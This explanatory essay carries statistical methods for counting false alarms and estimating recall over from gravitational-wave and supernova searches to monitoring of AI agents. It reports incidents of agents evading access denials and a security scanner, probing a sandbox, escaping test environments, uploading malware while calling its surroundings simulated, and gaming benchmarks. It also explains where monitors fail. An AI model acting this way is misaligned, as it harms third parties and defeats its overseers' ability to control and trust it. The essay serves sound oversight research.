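Gravitational-wave searches use time slides to count false alarms. The software adds an offset, such as 0.1 seconds, to all of one detector's timestamps and searches again for pairs of matching signals. A real wave's signals in the two detectors no longer line up, so any pairs that remain are accidental. Each new offset, such as 0.2 seconds, gives another set of accidental pairs.

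Abbott, Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *GW150914*, explain how this worked for the first wave ever detected, which arrived on 14 September 2015:

1. The search covered 16 days of data from both detectors.
2. About ten million time slides turned this into the equivalent of 608,000 years of noise.
3. No accidental pair in those 608,000 years was as strong as GW150914, so noise that strong should occur less than about once in 608,000 years.
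4. The team had searched three classes of waveform, each of which could have produced a false alarm, so it multiplied the rate by three. This gave a false-alarm rate of less than one in 203,000 years.
5. The chance of such a false alarm during the 16 days was therefore less than two in ten million, or 5.1 sigma.

The second-strongest candidate, from 12 October, was much less convincing. Noise that strong occurs about once every 2.3 years, so there was a 2% chance of seeing it in 16 days.

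The method becomes much more powerful with more data. Tripling the data triples both the number of possible offsets and the length of each shifted copy, so the total length of shifted data grows about ninefold. After such an increase, *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016) gives a new limit for GW150914 of less than one false alarm in 1.7 million years.

### When the noise is not independent

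Time slides work only if the noise in one detector is independent of the noise in the other. If something disturbs both at once, shifting the timestamps separates the two signals, as it would those from a real wave, so the false alarm is left out of the count. *Characterization of transient noise in Advanced LIGO* (2016) considers lightning, which strikes somewhere on Earth tens of times a second and sets off magnetic fields that circle the globe. Physicists generated magnetic fields at the detectors, measured the response, and found that the global fields from lightning were too weak to produce strong signals.

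Each site also has sensors for vibration, sound, radio and magnetic fields. According to *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott et al., 2016), the disturbances these sensors recorded in the second around GW150914 could explain at most 6% of its strength.

Reusing the same data also limits how accurately the false alarm rate can be estimated. Wąs, Bizouard and colleagues (2009) calculated the error in *On the background estimation by time slides* for a four-month search with a target of one false alarm every three years. If both detectors produce noise signals equally often, 100 slides give an error of about 30%, and adding more slides never brings it below 2%. If one detector produces only a single noise signal in four months, the error stays at about 100%, because that detector's noise rate is estimated from one event no matter how many stretches of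 the other detector's data it is paired with.

Estimates of the false-alarm rate can also be wrong. *MADGRAV* (Inguglia, Haigh and colleagues, 2026) searched 443 days of LIGO data with an autoencoder. The team tested their false-alarm rates by treating each accidental pair as a real candidate, and found the rates were 1.4 to 5.6 times too low, depending on the observing period. This was mainly because their program counted an accidental pair against a candidate only if the pair beat the candidate on two scores at once. After they corrected the rates, 47 of their 48 candidates still passed.

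### Shuffling the labels on AI logs

The closest counterpart for AI systems is to shuffle the labels that show which model ran each session. Suppose a monitor flags 60 of 10,000 sessions with a new model and 40 of 10,000 with the old one. If the developer repeatedly reassigns the labels at random across all the sessions, a gap of 20 or more appears in about 6% of the shuffles, so the difference could be chance.

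*AgentProv* (2026) applies this method to agents to test whether two online services behave like the same model. It gives both services the same tool-use tasks, pools the answers to each task and shuffles the service labels 1,000 times. The test reports a difference only if the real gap between the services is larger than 95% of the shuffled gaps. *Measured or Real?* (2026) uses shuffling to check a statistical procedure for comparing models. Shuffling the labels removed any real differences, so the procedure should have falsely reported a difference in about 5% of shuffles. It did so in 5% to 7% on four benchmarks, which is within the margin of error for 200 shuffles.

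Shuffling relies on a form of the independence assumption called exchangeability. If there is no real difference between the groups, swapping their labels must not change the probability of the data. Timestamps often violate this assumption. A developer might want to know whether flags cluster after prompt changes, but flags and prompt changes may both be more common during working hours. Shuffling timestamps across the whole week would then make a cluster look significant even if working hours alone explained it. Shuffling only among sessions from the same hour of the week would be safer, much as *AgentProv* shuffles only within each task.

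These tests count false alarms in comparisons between groups. *Hodoscope* (2026), for example, describes a tool that looks for behaviours that are more common in one group of trajectories than in another. Shuffling the group labels would probably show how many such differences arise by chance, though this is an inference. The tool is less likely to find a misbehaviour that is equally common in every group, and it may miss one that occurs in only a few trajectories.

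Counting false alarms for single sessions is harder. A developer could run two monitors and treat sessions flagged by both as the equivalent of LIGO's pairs. If each monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand of 10 million sessions, matching the first monitor's results with the second's results from different sessions would produce about ten accidental pairs. But both monitors read the same session, so they may make the same mistakes, like the two detection stages in the last section. If 10% of their false alarms overlapped, there would be about 1,000 false pairs, while the shuffled results would still show only about ten.

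LIGO once had a similar arrangement at Hanford, where two detectors shared a vacuum system. *GW070605* (Fong, Cannon and colleagues, 2026) left one of them out of a reanalysis because its noise was not independent of the other's.

### Planting events

Time slides measure only false alarms. To measure missed events, physicists and astronomers use injection tests: they add simulated events to real data and count how many the software finds. *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (2026) describes adding artificial points of light to images before the subtraction step, some in galaxies and some away from any galaxy. In an earlier test on simulated Rubin images, the software found half of the simulated supernovae at a brightness of 5.8 sigma, according to *SNIa-Cosmology Analysis Results from Simulated LSST Images* (2021).

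Inguglia and colleagues planted more than 300,000 simulated black-hole mergers. Their program recovered 4–7% of those with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 and just over half of those with a ratio of 20. Even at a ratio of 80, it missed between 3% and 11%. From these results, they predicted it would find about 46.5 of the mergers already in LIGO's catalogues, and it found 46.

That is a good match, but the simulated mergers were of kinds that physicists already knew how to model, as were most of those in the catalogues. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the program would detect a source that nobody has modelled. A good result also doesn't guarantee that the program will catch any particular event. It missed GW190521, a famous merger of very massive black holes. The autoencoder flagged the event, but the later stages ranked it too low.

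Even for known kinds of event, recall depends on the mix of events. Among catalogued mergers with a ratio above 10, the program found 8% of those below 30 times the Sun's mass and 53% of those above 100 times. Its recall would be 31% if half of all mergers were light and half heavy, but 13% if nine in ten were light. *Search for Compact Binary Coalescences with Sub-solar Mass Components* (2026) therefore reweights one set of injections to estimate recall separately for different assumed populations. Reweighting can't estimate recall for a kind of event that the set doesn't include.

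Some injections also test the search teams. During one observing run, LIGO and its European partner Virgo agreed to have simulated signals added to their data without the teams knowing when or how many. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that one of these signals was missing from the final list of candidates because a data-quality rule had excluded the period of heavy ground vibration in which it arrived. In September 2010, the teams identified another simulated signal as a strong candidate and learned that it was a test only after completing their analysis.

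Someone also has to keep a record of the simulated signals used as tests. Fong and colleagues were reanalysing old LIGO data when they found a signal from 5 June 2007 that looked like two neutron stars merging. They calculated that noise would produce a signal this strong about once in 1.2 billion years. Then they found traces of a test in the detector's control data, with matching time and properties. Somebody had simulated the merger by moving a mirror, and the test wasn't on the public list of injections. They were right to rule out noise, but the false-alarm rate couldn't distinguish a real merger from a simulated one.

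### Planted sessions

An AI developer can plant sessions in which an agent misbehaves on purpose and count how many the monitor flags. Anthropic ran an injection test of this kind on both human testers and an automated check, using dangerous permission requests. OpenAI also tests its internal monitor, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that many of the monitor's roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts came from staff deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. Calculating the monitor's recall would also require the number of attempts it missed.

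The missing LIGO signal suggests that planted sessions should go through the whole system, including any filters that discard data and the step that alerts people. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. In 220 test conversations, a language model acting as a judge recorded a suspected fault 125 times, but none of the conversations failed the final check. That check looked only for crashes, missing replies and violations of a few fixed rules, and did not use the judge's scores. Testing the judge alone would have made the system look much better than it was.

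Planted sessions also need a reliable register, so that a later team doesn't count them as real incidents or train a new monitor on them as if they were real. The register should be kept where the monitor can't read it, because if the monitor can recognise planted sessions, its recall on them won't apply to real incidents.

### Which objects get a spectrum?

A spectrum is the nearest thing to an answer key for a transient, but most transients never get one. *The DESI Transients Survey* (2026) reports that only about 12% of the transients reported to the central registry have a classification. The brightest are far more likely to be classified. In a ZTF programme that aims to classify every transient above a certain brightness, *The Zwicky Transient Facility Bright Transient Survey. II* (2020) reports classifications for all those brighter than magnitude 17 but only 75% of those brighter than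 19. Only 23% were classified in a fainter group observed by Pan-STARRS, a survey in Hawaii.

Astronomers also choose objects for their scientific interest. *Spectroscopic Classification of Extragalactic Transients from CRTS* (2025) explains that one survey favoured new transients that were still brightening, objects that stayed bright and those in faint galaxies. The survey gave likely Type Ia supernovae lower priority because other teams were already studying them. This was a sensible use of telescope time, but the resulting spectra don't show how common each kind of transient is. They can also mislead anyone measuring a detector's performance. The ANTARES detector's 81% precision, for instance, covers only flagged transients that had spectra.

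Astronomers can partly correct for missing spectra. *ASAS-SN Rates V* (2026) estimates how often black holes tear stars apart, using 796 transients near the centres of galaxies, of which 662 (83%) have spectra. The sample includes 25 of these events. There would be about five more among the 134 objects without spectra if the events were equally common there, and about ten more if they were twice as common. The paper calculates its correction separately for each year and assumes that the unclassified objects are similar to the classified ones, which the available spectra can't confirm. An earlier paper in the series makes the same kind of assumption for supernovae of similar brightness, and found that most of the missing spectra were of objects in the southern sky.

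### Auditing a random sample

In AI logs, the flagged sessions are like the bright transients because they are the ones people examine. The best remedy is to have people read some sessions regardless of whether the monitor flagged them. Zhang and colleagues did this for whole batches of test conversations. In one batch of 100, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, none of which the final check had flagged.

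A developer with millions of sessions can instead sample from every part of the ranking and scale up the results. In this invented example, reviewers read 200 randomly chosen sessions from each of three groups:

| Anomaly score | Sessions | Read | Harmful | Estimated harmful in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 200 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 1,000,000 | 200 | 2 | 10,000 |
| Low | 8,990,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

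A developer who read only high-scoring sessions would estimate 1,000 harmful ones and miss the larger number in the middle group. The estimate for the middle group is rough, since two harmful sessions in 200 are consistent with about 1,200 to 36,000 in the whole group. The zero in the last row is even less informative.

### When reviewers find nothing

If a fraction p of sessions is harmful, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of about

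p = 3/n

For the low-scoring group, the limit is 3/200, or 1.5%. That allows for about 135,000 harmful sessions.

The same rule applies to recall. The final check in Zhang and colleagues' study caught none of 23 defects, so its recall for such defects could be as high as 3/23, or 13%.

The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful session they read. If a monitor does the checking and has recall r, the limit becomes

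p = 3/(rn)

Suppose a monitor with 50% recall checks 10 million sessions, and reviewers find that all its flags are false. The 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful sessions is then 3/(0.5 × 10,000,000), or six in 10 million. At that rate, the monitor would catch three harmful sessions on average, but it would catch none about 5% of the time.

The limit depends on r, which usually comes from planted sessions. If r were 13% instead of 50%, the limit would rise from six to 23. r could be zero for a kind of behaviour that nobody thought to plant, and then even 10 million sessions without a confirmed case would set no limit.

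### Correcting the monitor's count

When a monitor does flag sessions, a developer may want to estimate the true rate without checking every flag. Let f be the false positive rate and q the share of all sessions flagged. Flags come from harmful and ordinary sessions, so q = rp + f(1 − p). Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

p = (q − f)/(r − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models used as judges, with r and f measured on a sample that people have labelled.

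*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs of comments from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly called three of the other 94 similar, so r is 87.1% and f is 3.2%. If it called 10% of a large set similar, the corrected rate would be (0.10 − 0.032)/(0.871 − 0.032), or about 8%. If it called 5% similar, the corrected rate would be about 2%. But with three errors in 94 pairs, the true f could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so in the 5% case the true rate could be zero or more than 4%.

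If the monitor flags a smaller share than f, the formula gives a negative number of events. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used the correction to estimate how often language models recommended titles that were not in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

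At very low base rates, even an excellent measurement of f is not accurate enough to estimate the number of harmful sessions. The last section's monitor flags about 10,009 of 10 million sessions, nine of them harmful. With the exact values of r and f, the formula correctly gives ten harmful sessions. With an estimate of f that is 1% too low, the formula gives 121, and with one that is 1% too high, it gives −101. To measure f to within about 1%, reviewers would have to check roughly 10 million ordinary sessions. Chance alone also moves the number of false flags up or down by about 100.

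The correction also assumes that r and f stay the same. If unfamiliar tools raised the false positive rate, as in Abbasi and colleagues' test, a developer who kept using the old rate would mistake most of the extra false flags for attacks.

If harmful sessions are this rare, it is better to review the flagged sessions. Reviewers who read all 10,009 and recognise the nine harmful ones can divide nine by the recall of 0.9 to estimate that there were ten in total, without needing f. This takes thousands of reviews, and the recall still has to be measured with planted sessions that resemble the real ones.

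## How do AI developers monitor deployed systems now, and what have they found?

OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor the work of their own AI agents, and both published some results in 2026. Most of these monitors are language models with written instructions about what to flag. They resemble the astronomers' supernova classifiers more than an Isolation Forest, because they compare each session with a description of misbehaviour rather than measuring how much it differs from other sessions. The description can be broad enough to cover unforeseen ways of breaking a rule, as with OpenAI's monitor, which looks for anything that seems to conflict with the user's intent or company rules. But its instructions don't cover strange behaviour that conflicts with neither.

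### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). The monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and processes the whole trajectory, including the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. It assigns suspicious sessions a category and a severity level, and staff read only those sessions. OpenAI has a particular reason to monitor these agents because some can access the code and documents behind its safeguards.

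In five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of these came from deliberate tests. No real session triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where an agent pursues a hidden goal.

If "tens of millions" means anything from 10 to 100 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert on between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 sessions. It raised about seven a day, fewer than the ten that Fink sends its astronomers each night. Even if all 1,000 alerts had been false, the false positive rate would have been no more than about one in 10,000 ordinary sessions. The alerts don't show how often agents misbehave unprompted, because "many" could mean 300 of the 1,000 or 900.

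In one of the real cases, an agent got an "Access is denied" error. It tried several ways around the restriction, disguising its actions and splitting the work into steps that each looked harmless, before it switched to a permitted method. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged the workarounds. Rewording the instructions made similar incidents rarer but did not stop them.

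The count of zero at the highest level is harder to interpret. If the monitor recognised every case, finding none in 10 million sessions would put the true rate below three in 10 million with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. If it recognised one case in ten, the limit would be three in a million, or about 30 of the 10 million sessions. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in ordinary use, so the actual limit is unknown. The monitor may well miss a larger share of scheming than of clumsy rule-breaking, since a scheming agent would have a reason to hide its goal.

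Some evidence suggests that recall is high for more visible problems. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, and it found others that nobody had reported. If staff had reported 30 incidents, catching all 30 would put recall for incidents of that kind above about 90%. But employees report what they happen to notice, such as an agent that touched a file it should have left alone, so their reports provide less evidence about incidents that are hard to see, much as spectra provide less evidence about faint transients.

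The monitor also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage changes to code. OpenAI cautions that the test is easier than real use in several ways.

### A model that works for days

A monitor that waits for a session to end is poorly suited to an agent that works for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such model, which disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring and found failures that its tests before deployment had missed.

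In one case, the model was trying to speed up the training of a small language model, a task with a public competition. It had been told to post results only to an internal Slack channel, but it followed the competition's rules, which called for submission to a public website. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent about an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to keep it from the outside world, and then posted its result. OpenAI soon withdrew the submission, but a monitor that raised an alert after the posting could not have undone its effects, because other competitors had already seen it and six later record-setting entries cite it.

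In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the first attempt, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. The scanner could not use that information because it checked only single actions. Astronomers' real–bogus classifiers have a similar weakness.

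OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that checks the trajectory as it grows for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the work continue. Having the user review alerts is cheap and quick, but the user wants the task finished, as Anthropic's paid testers did when most of them approved a dangerous command. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less often.

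OpenAI tested the new safeguards by running the model again in a small set of reconstructed situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command did no damage because it timed out, so its low rating may partly reflect luck.

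Replaying past incidents is a form of injection test that uses real incidents instead of simulated ones. These incidents are more realistic than anything a tester would invent, but the designers built the safeguards with these failures in mind, so the test can't measure recall for new kinds of failure. The model also behaves differently from run to run, so if a replay produces no alert, someone has to check whether the monitor missed a bad action or the model didn't take one.

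OpenAI found that models that improved on tests built from past incidents also behaved more safely in real use, which suggests that the improvement carries over at least partly. In July, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access.

### Sessions that no monitor read

The same month, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitor, which wasn't running on those agents, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

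In March OpenAI had said that less than 0.1% of its traffic was unmonitored, mostly from unusual or local setups. That figure covered only internal coding work, and an agent taking a test can do as much harm as one writing code. Even within coding work, 0.1% of 10 million sessions would be 10,000, and those sessions are unlikely to be a random sample, because people with unusual setups may also be doing unusual things.

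Anthropic had a similar gap in its monitoring. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside company had built the test environment and mistakenly left it connected to the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic was already monitoring its internal coding agents, but for most tests it only ran automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Like the random reviews in the earlier example, such a sample would probably miss a one-off incident.

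Logging can also fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting meant for internal use that stopped the filters from blocking harmful biological content in contractors' chats and from recording what they had flagged. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, reread everything people had written in the affected period. That model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

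Astronomers have blind spots too, but Rubin Observatory knows which parts of the sky still lack templates and publishes how much it has covered. AI developers seem to have discovered some of their gaps in monitoring only after something went wrong. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how well they can oversee their agents and intervene in the agents' actions.

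### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic found its three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. An AI agent had helped choose which transcripts to scan, and it missed some. Staff found the missed transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

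In September, Anthropic described a much wider search, covering roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that contained traces of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million, which is far below the one-in-a-million base rate in the earlier example. If the second stage had wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the transcripts it received, people would have had 9,200 more to read.

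Finding all four incidents again is encouraging, but with so few, a search with a recall of only 47% would still find all of them about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the incidents looked like when it designed the search. The first stage would have discarded any serious misbehaviour that left no trace of internet access, so the result is little evidence of how well the search finds other kinds of misbehaviour.

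Anthropic then tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents:

- New monitors that can block an action before it happens caught this kind of behaviour reliably.
- The cybersecurity filters on a public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three of the incidents reported in July.
- The automated check in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three.
- New monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards would have missed the worst incident, although they caught the others.

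In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public repository from which most Python programs are installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that nobody was being harmed. The blocking monitors probably did better because they look for actions that are warning signs whatever the model writes about them, such as an attempt to break out of a test environment.

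Monitoring can also fail when people review the flags. In April, Anthropic stopped changing its models' training environments and checked them all. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It later found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Problems were too common for a low base rate to fully explain these mistakes. Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

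Anthropic and OpenAI have reported fairly similar findings so far. Agents get around restrictions to finish their tasks, sometimes at other people's expense. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds four milder kinds of case. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and in another it reached data that should have required a fee or an access token. Anthropic found no sign in its four serious incidents that a model had goals beyond its task, and OpenAI said the same in March about its coding agents. Both conclusions depend partly on what the models wrote about their own reasons. Anthropic first described its July incidents as mainly operational failures, because Claude had called the internet a simulation, and later said it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's own account.

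### Clio

Anthropic had built a more open-ended tool two years earlier. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a system that sorts conversations between people and Claude without a list of things to find:

1. Claude notes some attributes of each conversation, such as its topic, language and number of turns.
2. The system groups similar conversations into clusters.
3. Claude gives each cluster a title and a summary that leave out private details.
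4. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that staff can browse.

Web and app development was one of the largest categories in the million conversations Clio analyzed, at more than 10%. Clio also found thousands of smaller clusters, on subjects such as dream interpretation and crossword hints. Its most useful finding for safety was a network of automated accounts producing spam to influence search engines. None of the network's conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, so a monitor reading them one at a time would have had nothing to flag.

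Anthropic also compared Clio's judgements with those of its existing safety classifiers and found that they agreed fairly well across clusters, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, Clio sometimes caught harmful requests that the classifiers had missed because the user had asked for a translation. It also exposed false alarms, such as job seekers' CVs and combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons games. The correlation measures only agreement, so both systems could have missed the same conversations.

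Anthropic credits Clio with finding "unknown unknowns", which seems fair for patterns that many conversations share. But to protect privacy, Clio shows a cluster only if it contains enough different users or conversations, so it hides the isolated items that an Isolation Forest would rank highest. An astronomer who used it on ZTF alerts might learn of an unexpected group of supernovae with missing host galaxies, but would not see a single explosion unlike any other.

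Clio also focuses on what people use Claude for, rather than on what agents do, which is the focus of the newer monitors. According to the company's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Clio is still in use. Hodoscope, the tool for comparing groups of trajectories, searches in a more open-ended way and does cover agents.

### Translating internal activity into text

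Several of the monitors above depend on the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring it, but warned that this misses some misbehaviour and that the chain of thought might become less informative as developers change how they build models. There are now signs of this. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

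Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore also looks at activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes between reading its input and producing its output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate them. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

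The design is the same as that of the astronomers' autoencoders, except that the narrow middle layer is a piece of writing. Astronomers rank objects by reconstruction error, while Anthropic reads the text in the middle. When the company examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it used these texts to find cases where the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested but did not say so.

The training directly rewards a text only for helping to rebuild the activation, not for being true or readable. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, notes that the translations can contain false claims and vary with the layer of the network they come from, so investigators need other evidence before they rely on a repeated theme. Lindsey reports that some of Anthropic's production monitors now use tools of this type, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a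 main line of defence. They helped only a little with the Mythos 5 incident, where Anthropic's analysis of the activations weakly suggested that the model was less sure it was in a simulation than it claimed to be.

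## What have anomaly detectors found in AI systems so far?

Some researchers have built detectors that, like the astronomers' programs, work without a description of what to look for. Several search the logs of agents. Others examine the numbers a model computes internally, to look for problems that the logs don't show.

### An Isolation Forest on agents' plans

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) tried one of the astronomers' algorithms on agents' plans, which list the steps an agent takes to complete a task. The test set had 1,000 valid plans and 836 faulty ones. Advani made the faulty ones by having GPT-5 insert one to three steps that didn't belong, such as a search for new apps in a list of changes to a customer's phone service.

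Advani converted each step of a plan into an embedding, averaged the embeddings and gave the average to an Isolation Forest. It flagged 70% of the faulty plans, but only 43% of its flags were correct. Random flags would have been correct slightly more often, because 46% of the plans were faulty. Advani blames the averaging, since one wrong step in ten makes up only a tenth of the average. Averaging is probably not the whole explanation, because a type of autoencoder that also worked from averages flagged 57% of the faulty plans, and 86% of its flags were correct.

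Advani's own detector is an autoencoder that reads a plan's steps in order. It also learns to match plans to tasks, so a sensible plan for the wrong task should get a high anomaly score. On the same test set, it had 94% precision and 91% recall. When instructed to judge the plans, Gemini Flash 1.5 and GPT-4o Mini did about as well but took roughly 20 times as long. The autoencoder did worse on plans of more than ten steps, and a real session can have hundreds.

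Advani also ran the detector on two collections of failures recorded by other researchers. It caught 86% of the 3,802 failures in one and 92% of the 184 in the other. Neither collection includes ordinary plans, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

Statistics on hand-chosen features did badly in another comparison. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of producing reports that explain why agents fail. Four of the methods applied standard statistics, such as significance tests and clustering, to 40 to 60 features of each trajectory, and a language model wrote up the results. In the researchers' own system, some language-model agents read a sample of trajectories and suggest patterns, and others test each pattern on every trajectory. A language-model judge compared the reports 48 times and never preferred one from the statistical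 methods. This is weak evidence about detection, because the judge rated explanations and the statistical methods had only one model call to write theirs.

### How Hodoscope compares groups

The tool described in *Hodoscope* compares groups of trajectories to find habits instead of outliers. Its designers, three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, compared different models doing the same tasks, or one model doing different tasks. The tool works as follows:

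1. It splits every trajectory into single actions, each consisting of a tool call and its result.
2. A language model summarises each action in two short lines that give what the agent did and why, leaving out the names of files and projects.
3. A second model turns each summary into an embedding of 3,072 numbers. A standard technique called t-SNE reduces these to two, which gives every action a place on a map, with similar actions close together.
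4. The program estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map.
5. It subtracts the average density of the other groups and colours the places where one group exceeds the rest in red.
6. A person clicks on points in the red areas, reads the actions and decides whether they matter.

For K groups, the quantity in step 5 at a point p on the map is

Δ(p) = f(p) − (sum of the other groups' densities at p)/(K − 1)

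where f is the density of the group under examination.

The summaries keep irrelevant details from shaping the map. An agent reading 20 lines of a file is doing much the same thing in any project, so the summaries should be nearly the same. Without this step, actions could cluster by project, much as the radio light curves grouped by patch of sky.

### A flaw in a coding benchmark

In the Commit0 benchmark, an agent has to rewrite code that was removed from a software project. The benchmark's designers had left the project's version history in place, so an agent could find and copy the original code. When the Carnegie Mellon researchers compared 15 models on this benchmark, the map showed a red cluster of version-history commands for MiniMax-M2.5. The researchers reported the flaw, and the benchmark's maintainers removed the history and retested the affected models.

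| Model | Score before the fix | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from solving eight tasks to solving three, and each of the other models solved two fewer. For any single model, a drop of two tasks could be chance. The evidence is stronger for MiniMax-M2.5, whose running time also rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds when it had to write the code itself.

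The researchers also rediscovered two known problems. A model called iQuest-Coder used the same trick on another coding benchmark, SWE-bench. GPT-5 passed some tasks on ImpossibleBench, which no agent can pass honestly, by editing the tests or adding code for special cases. Each search took less than ten minutes of a person's time and required reading at most 12 actions.

A language-model monitor might have missed the copying. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of the version-history commands from SWE-bench, it classified the command as routine. After they described the copying, it identified the problem immediately. This was only one trajectory, but it shows how a monitor can fail to flag a problem that it could identify from a description.

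### How many actions a reviewer has to read

Hodoscope can also order the actions for a reviewer to read. It starts with the action in the most distinctive part of the map. At each later step, it multiplies each action's density weight by its distance from the nearest action already chosen, and picks the action with the highest result. The reviewer therefore sees varied examples, mostly from places where the group stands out.

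The table shows how many actions a reviewer would read, on average, up to and including the first confirmed case of misbehaviour. The researchers also repeated the test with parts of the method removed.

| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
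| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Without density weighting, the program picks actions that are far apart on the map. This took more reading than random order in all three tests. The results varied a lot from run to run, so this method may not be worse than random, but spreading out the picks didn't help. An Isolation Forest also favours isolated points, and most of the isolated points in these tests were probably harmless one-offs.

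The researchers used HDBSCAN, a clustering program, to pick out actions that fit none of the other groups' clusters. It has a similar weakness, in that it can't distinguish an action that one agent took once from a habit that only one model has. On SWE-bench it did worse than random order, even though the researchers had chosen its settings using the correct answers.

Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. In the other two tests, a reviewer who started with the target group's most common kinds of action would have found the misbehaviour almost as quickly.

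The counts in the table apply only if the reviewer already knows which group to examine. On Commit0, a reviewer who didn't suspect MiniMax-M2.5 would have had 15 lists to start on, one for each model.

Misbehaviour was also common in these tests, making up 17.3% of the target group's actions on Commit0, 1.1% on ImpossibleBench and 3.3% on SWE-bench. The results for random-order review are consistent with these shares, since a reviewer reading in random order needs about 1/p actions to find a behaviour that makes up a fraction p of them. If misbehaviour made up one action in a million, the reviewer would need to read about a million actions. Hodoscope's 23-fold advantage on ImpossibleBench would probably disappear at that rate, because a handful of cases among millions of actions would not form a dense cluster.

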